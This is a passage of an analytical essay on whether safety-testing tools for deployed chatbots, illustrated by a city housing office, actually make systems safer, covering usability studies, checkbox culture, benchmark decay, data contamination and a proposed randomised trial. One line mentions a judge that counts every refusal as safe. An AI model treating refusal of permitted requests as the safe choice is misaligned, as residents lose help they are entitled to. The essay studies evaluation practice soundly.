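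The main objection to exempting small organisations is that harm depends on what a system does rather than on the size of the organisation using it. A letting agency with five employees can wrongly turn away a tenant with a housing voucher just as a large one can, and a small charity may advise thousands of people. Evidence from independent hospitals also suggests that organisations with few resources are the least likely to test voluntarily, so exempting them would remove the duty where it could make the most difference. Vendors whose customers were all exempt would also have less reason to test.

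The better argument is for exempting small deployers from some of the paperwork while keeping a short test for uses that could lead to someone losing a home, a job or medical care. The vendor could run the expensive general tests once for all its customers, as New York's rules on shared audits partly allow. The deployer would add perhaps 30 questions about its own rules, check the answers, and keep them in case an inspector asked for them. This is a low standard, but Eastmere's officer and a housing colleague could meet it in about a day once the connection worked, and an inspector who knew the benefit rules could check the result in an hour.

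## Whether running the tool makes the system safer

An inspector can confirm that Eastmere ran its 30 questions and kept the answers, but residents benefit only if the test finds real faults and somebody fixes them. A popular, easy-to-use tool may still miss real faults or find ones that nobody fixes.

### What toolmakers usually measure

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, looked for evidence that such tools work. The three researchers have built some themselves. They began with 243 tools, removed those unavailable or unsuitable, and chose 27 of the remaining 145. Ten were software toolkits, and the others included documentation templates and workshop guides. They read 37 publications about these tools. Because they chose the tools for variety, their counts can't be used as estimates for all tools.

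Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of usability. Participants often came from the evaluators' contacts or company, and typically used the tool alone on a public dataset about loans or reoffending. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness. Two of those studied the "initial effectiveness" of a workshop guide rather than software.

Usability can conflict with effectiveness, because people may rely too much on a tool that is easy to use. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an AI system that helps researchers review scientific literature. Users rated its usability positively, but 22 of the 63 reported high trust in its summaries without further checking.

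People's opinions of a system may also be a poor guide to its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. More explicit warnings slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but not its influence on them. An evaluation of a testing tool should therefore record what deployers do, as well as whether they like the tool.

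Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing standards from education research. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges studies of teaching methods by a common procedure. A good study has internal validity, meaning the method itself caused the improvement. Researchers usually establish this by comparing pupils taught with the method to a similar control group. The comparison can still fail if many pupils drop out, or if some move from one group's class to the other's. A study also needs external validity, meaning its results apply to other schools.

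Berman and colleagues also recommend writing down a theory of change, the steps by which the tool should achieve its purpose. In Eastmere's, the officer might run the test after each edit, read the failures and get their causes repaired, so that residents receive fewer wrong answers. Researchers can measure each step. If 80% of deployers run a test, half of those read the failures, and half of those repair something, only 20% have improved their system.

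Education also shows the risk of relying on one measure. Pupils can score higher because they have become better at taking tests, and a chatbot's score can rise in much the same way.

### What fairness toolkits changed

Balayn and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in practice. In 2022 they interviewed 30 machine learning practitioners, 20 of whom had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. The other ten first described how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. They then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task about the use of medical services.

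Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair, compared metrics and considered remedies. The experienced users said toolkits saved them time and helped them explain fairness to colleagues.

But 12 of the 30 took the toolkit at face value: six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience of fairness, and two of the 11 with the most. They ran every available metric without considering what each meant or whether it suited the task. They then declared the model satisfactory if certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. This is an example of "checkbox culture". An officer at Eastmere would do the same by running every test in Moonshot and reporting the grades without asking whether any of the tests concerned housing benefit.

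The toolkits had no visible effect, good or bad, on how people thought about wider questions of harm, such as whether a hospital should make such predictions at all.

The study can't separate the toolkit's effect from that of the tutorial and the interviewers' questions, because no group of newcomers did the second task without them. One newcomer credited the discussion more than the toolkit. The difference between newcomers and the most experienced group could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08).

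Who people learn from may matter more than which software they use. All ten participants who had learned about fairness partly through researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the task. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code did not think about what the metrics meant. This is another reason for Eastmere to involve a housing officer.

### Whether a pass makes people less careful

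A good score could do harm if it falsely reassures people and they stop looking for faults. No published experiment seems to have tested whether deployers check less after receiving a passing safety score.

The closest experiment concerns program code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review some of the programs, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 reviews listed an average of 42% of the planted faults, but developers reported a median of 50% with or without one.

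If the developers with a GPT-4 review had also found half of the faults it missed, they would have reported about 71% of the faults. They may have fallen short partly because those faults were also harder for people to find. But the developers also concentrated on the lines the review mentioned. They were no more confident and took no less time, so the review seems to have directed their attention rather than made them lazy. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated review only after a person has finished checking.

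A review that lists faults is different from one that gives the system a pass. One GPT-4 review found nothing wrong with a program that had four planted faults, but too few people saw that review to support any conclusion.

Other studies suggest that people take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a study of labels for AI-generated images in which people were more likely to believe unlabeled content, even when it was false. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in fields such as aviation overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

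Automated tests may also get less scrutiny than they need. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six large open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub's continuous integration service. After adoption, reviewers' comments on test code fell to a median of zero. The service may not have caused the whole decline, because other things also changed in those years and the projects differed. Eastmere could have a similar problem if its test ran every night and nobody reread the questions.

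Some evidence points the other way. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. Respondents also relied less on test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written code. However, these are self-reports, while Tufano's team recorded what reviewers did.

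The public might also become less cautious if a deployer displayed its result. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label. Better ratings increased trust and intention to use the product. Products without a label did about as well as those with a middling one, so an untested chatbot might lose little by having no label. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) notes that earlier studies of certificates and labels disagree, with some finding no effect on trust. None of this research shows whether people check a product's answers less when it has a reassuring label.

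### Tests that go out of date

A test can lose its value even when people use it carefully. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers wanted their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold model makers to account. These purposes don't include telling a housing office whether its chatbot is ready.

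The developers often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other companies had adopted it. Those who worked in industry tested their own companies' products with red teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks, and changed their tests as they learned more.

Only one of the five developers regularly updated a published benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs and did not plan to, because they had little incentive and the work can be expensive. One, who worked on mental health, had needed group training sessions and several rounds of marking to get clinicians to agree on what counted as harm. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't represent all developers, but their reasons would apply to many academic projects.

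A benchmark that is no longer maintained does not test for new dangers. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older benchmark would not cover. A benchmark also stops being useful for comparing models once they all score near the top. Li and colleagues point out that software packages can be marked as obsolete, but benchmarks have no such convention and people continue to use old ones. The one developer who made regular updates estimated an expiry date for each dataset. Any toolmaker could print such a date beside the score.

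Publication itself can spoil a test through data contamination, the problem that worried half of Harvey's participants. A model that saw the questions in training can learn to handle them without becoming safer on similar ones. If it now passes every question it has seen, and its training had no effect on the rest, then

measured failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of questions seen)

Suppose an application fails 10% of new questions, but its model saw 60% of the test questions during training and answers all of those correctly. Its measured failure rate is 10% × 0.4 = 4%, so it scores 96% and passes a 95% threshold, though it would score only 90% on new questions.

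A tester can check for this problem by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. The margin of error is about six points with 100 new questions, which is as large as the gap, and about three points with 400.

Eastmere's private questions are less exposed if its agreement with the model provider forbids training on them. But the officer could still spoil them by rewording the chatbot's instructions until it passes all 30. The chatbot might then improve on those questions but not on others. The officer should avoid looking at some of the questions while fixing the chatbot, and regularly draw new ones from the log.

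Having an AI model write replacements would take little effort, but a person would have to check them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written statements about what a piece of code should do. They judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Housing officers may do better on rules they use every day, but they should look up each expected answer instead of deciding whether it seems right.

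### Measuring the three degrees of uptake

Toolmakers could measure real use much better. Berman and colleagues found no public figures on monthly users for the 27 tools they studied, and no evidence that anyone used seven of them. The table shows what a tool could record for each level of uptake.

| Degree | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Run once | A completed test of the deployer's own application | The user may have run only the example in the manual |
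| Run again after changes | A new test after the instructions, documents or model changed | The provider may change the model without notice |
| Acted on | A failed question, then a change, then several passes | Someone may have deleted the question, or it may have passed by luck |

The tool can detect a change to the chatbot's instructions without storing their text. Each time it runs, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the instructions. If the code differs from the previous one, someone has edited them.

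If a system answers a question badly half the time, it has a 50% chance of passing that question on the next run even if nothing has been fixed. Its chance of passing three times in a row is one in eight, so requiring three passes rules out most cases where the problem only appears to be fixed.

Usage records can reveal sensitive information. Questions in Eastmere's log may describe a resident's debts or illness, and a list of current failures would help an attacker. The tool could keep the details on the city's computer and send its maker only monthly totals. Even those totals might identify Eastmere if it were the only housing office in the region using the tool.

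A toolmaker that asks permission before collecting users' records protects those users but gets less representative figures, since a deployer that never reads its results has little reason to share them. Collecting totals by default would cover more deployers, but some public bodies would then refuse to install the tool. The toolmaker could instead invite a random sample of users to share their records and pay them for it, though it would have to report how many declined.

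### Planted faults and incident counts

A toolmaker can check whether a tool catches faults by planting some, as Tufano's team did. At Eastmere, a colleague could make a private copy of the chatbot, change the income limit on one page, delete the page on students and switch off a filter. The officer, unaware of the changes, would then run the test and try to repair whatever it finds.

The results should report the faults the tool detects separately from the faults the officer fixes. Suppose the colleague plants 20 faults over several sessions. The tool flags 15, and the officer traces the cause of nine and repairs eight. The tool detects 75% of the faults, but using it removes only 40%. Better explanations would probably help this officer more than additional questions. The method's main weakness is that people plant the faults they can think of, which are also the ones a test is most likely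 to cover.

*Silent Success* (2026) describes an automatic release check that passed in 48 seconds because the program skipped the half of its work that was failing. Each report should therefore have a third result, "not run", alongside pass and fail. It could also permanently include one deliberately wrong answer. If the test ever passes that answer, the officer knows that the test is broken and that its other passes can't be trusted.

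Incident counts are closer to what residents experience, but they are easy to misread. A city that starts testing may record more incidents simply because it is looking for them, and complaints miss the mistakes that residents never notice. It would be fairer for outsiders to check the same number of random conversations from every deployer, without knowing which deployers use the tool.

Organisations that choose to run the tool may have more careful staff, which could make their systems safer regardless of the tool. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) identifies a similar problem in ordinary software, where reviewers' experience and thoroughness may affect the number of bugs. Randomly assigning which deployers run the tool avoids this problem.

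### A randomised trial of default testing

A company that hosts chatbots could run such a trial by offering the same testing tool to all its customers. For a randomly chosen half, the test would run after every edit unless the customer switched it off. The other half would have to switch it on. After six months, researchers would compare how many customers in each group had run a test, repeated it and fixed something. They would also check 100 real conversations from each customer's chatbot.

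Suppose 20% of the opt-in group and 80% of the default-on group run the test, and their chatbots give wrong answers 8% and 6.5% of the time. The default has reduced wrong answers by 1.5 percentage points on average. It caused an extra 60% of deployers to test, so the reduction among those deployers is about

1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5 percentage points

This assumes that the default affects answers only by getting people to test, and that nobody refuses to test because of the default.

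Measuring the effect on safety would take a much larger trial than measuring the effect on use. The table gives the number of deployers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. It assumes that testing reduces wrong answers by 2.5 percentage points and that deployers' measured error rates have a standard deviation of six points. The second row assumes that use rises from 10% to 27%, the increase that the average default effect would produce.

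| Share that tests, opt-in → default-on | Needed to detect a change in use | Needed to detect a change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 80% | About 10 | About 250 |
| 10% → 27% | About 80 | More than 3,000 |

A trial with 100 deployers in each group could therefore show that a default works but not how it affects safety. Also measuring each deployer's error rate before the trial would reduce the numbers in the last column. With 250 deployers per group, the researchers would have to check 50,000 conversations. At a minute each and $50 an hour, that would cost about $42,000, and more if the checkers had to look up local rules.

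The education standards apply here too. Researchers should keep deployers in their original group even if they switch off the test or leave the service, because dropping them would make the default look better than it is. If one contractor maintains chatbots for several cities, those cities should all be in the same group, or the contractor may copy repairs from one group to the other. The researchers should also choose the main measure in advance and record any changes to the tool. If they find a chatbot answer that could cause someone to lose their home, they have to tell the deployer, even though this affects the result.

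Public agencies can take part in experiments of this kind. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's help. When staff had the algorithm, the agency's choices about which families to investigate differed less between social groups. The algorithm was a decision aid rather than a safety test, but the study measured what happened to families instead of whether staff liked the software.

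### When an imperfect test is better than none

Toolmakers can reply to their critics that an imperfect test still finds some faults. Balayn's findings on newcomers support this argument, since most of them used the toolkit uncritically but had hardly considered fairness without it. The argument is strongest for deployers that currently check nothing, because they have no checks to drop if the tool gives them a false sense of safety.

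The case that running a test makes a system safer is weaker where the test replaces something better. Suppose a housing officer who reads conversations every month finds four of ten faults, and a new test finds three others, for a total of seven. If the officer sees a good score and stops reading, the test alone finds only three.

The argument also fails if the test rewards the wrong behaviour, as Aymara's judge does by counting every refusal as safe. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes research on age discrimination in hiring where models that looked fair on standard metrics had a ten-point gap once researchers corrected biased labels in the test data. In some cases the measured discrimination reversed direction, so an employer relying on the original test could have adjusted the model to favour the wrong group.

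A pass can do further harm if it leads a city to launch a chatbot it would otherwise have held back, or to close the telephone line. It is therefore safer to use a narrow test to stop a release than to approve one. Eastmere could also follow Tufano's advice about timing and hide the score until a housing officer has read 20 randomly chosen conversations, which would take about 20 minutes.
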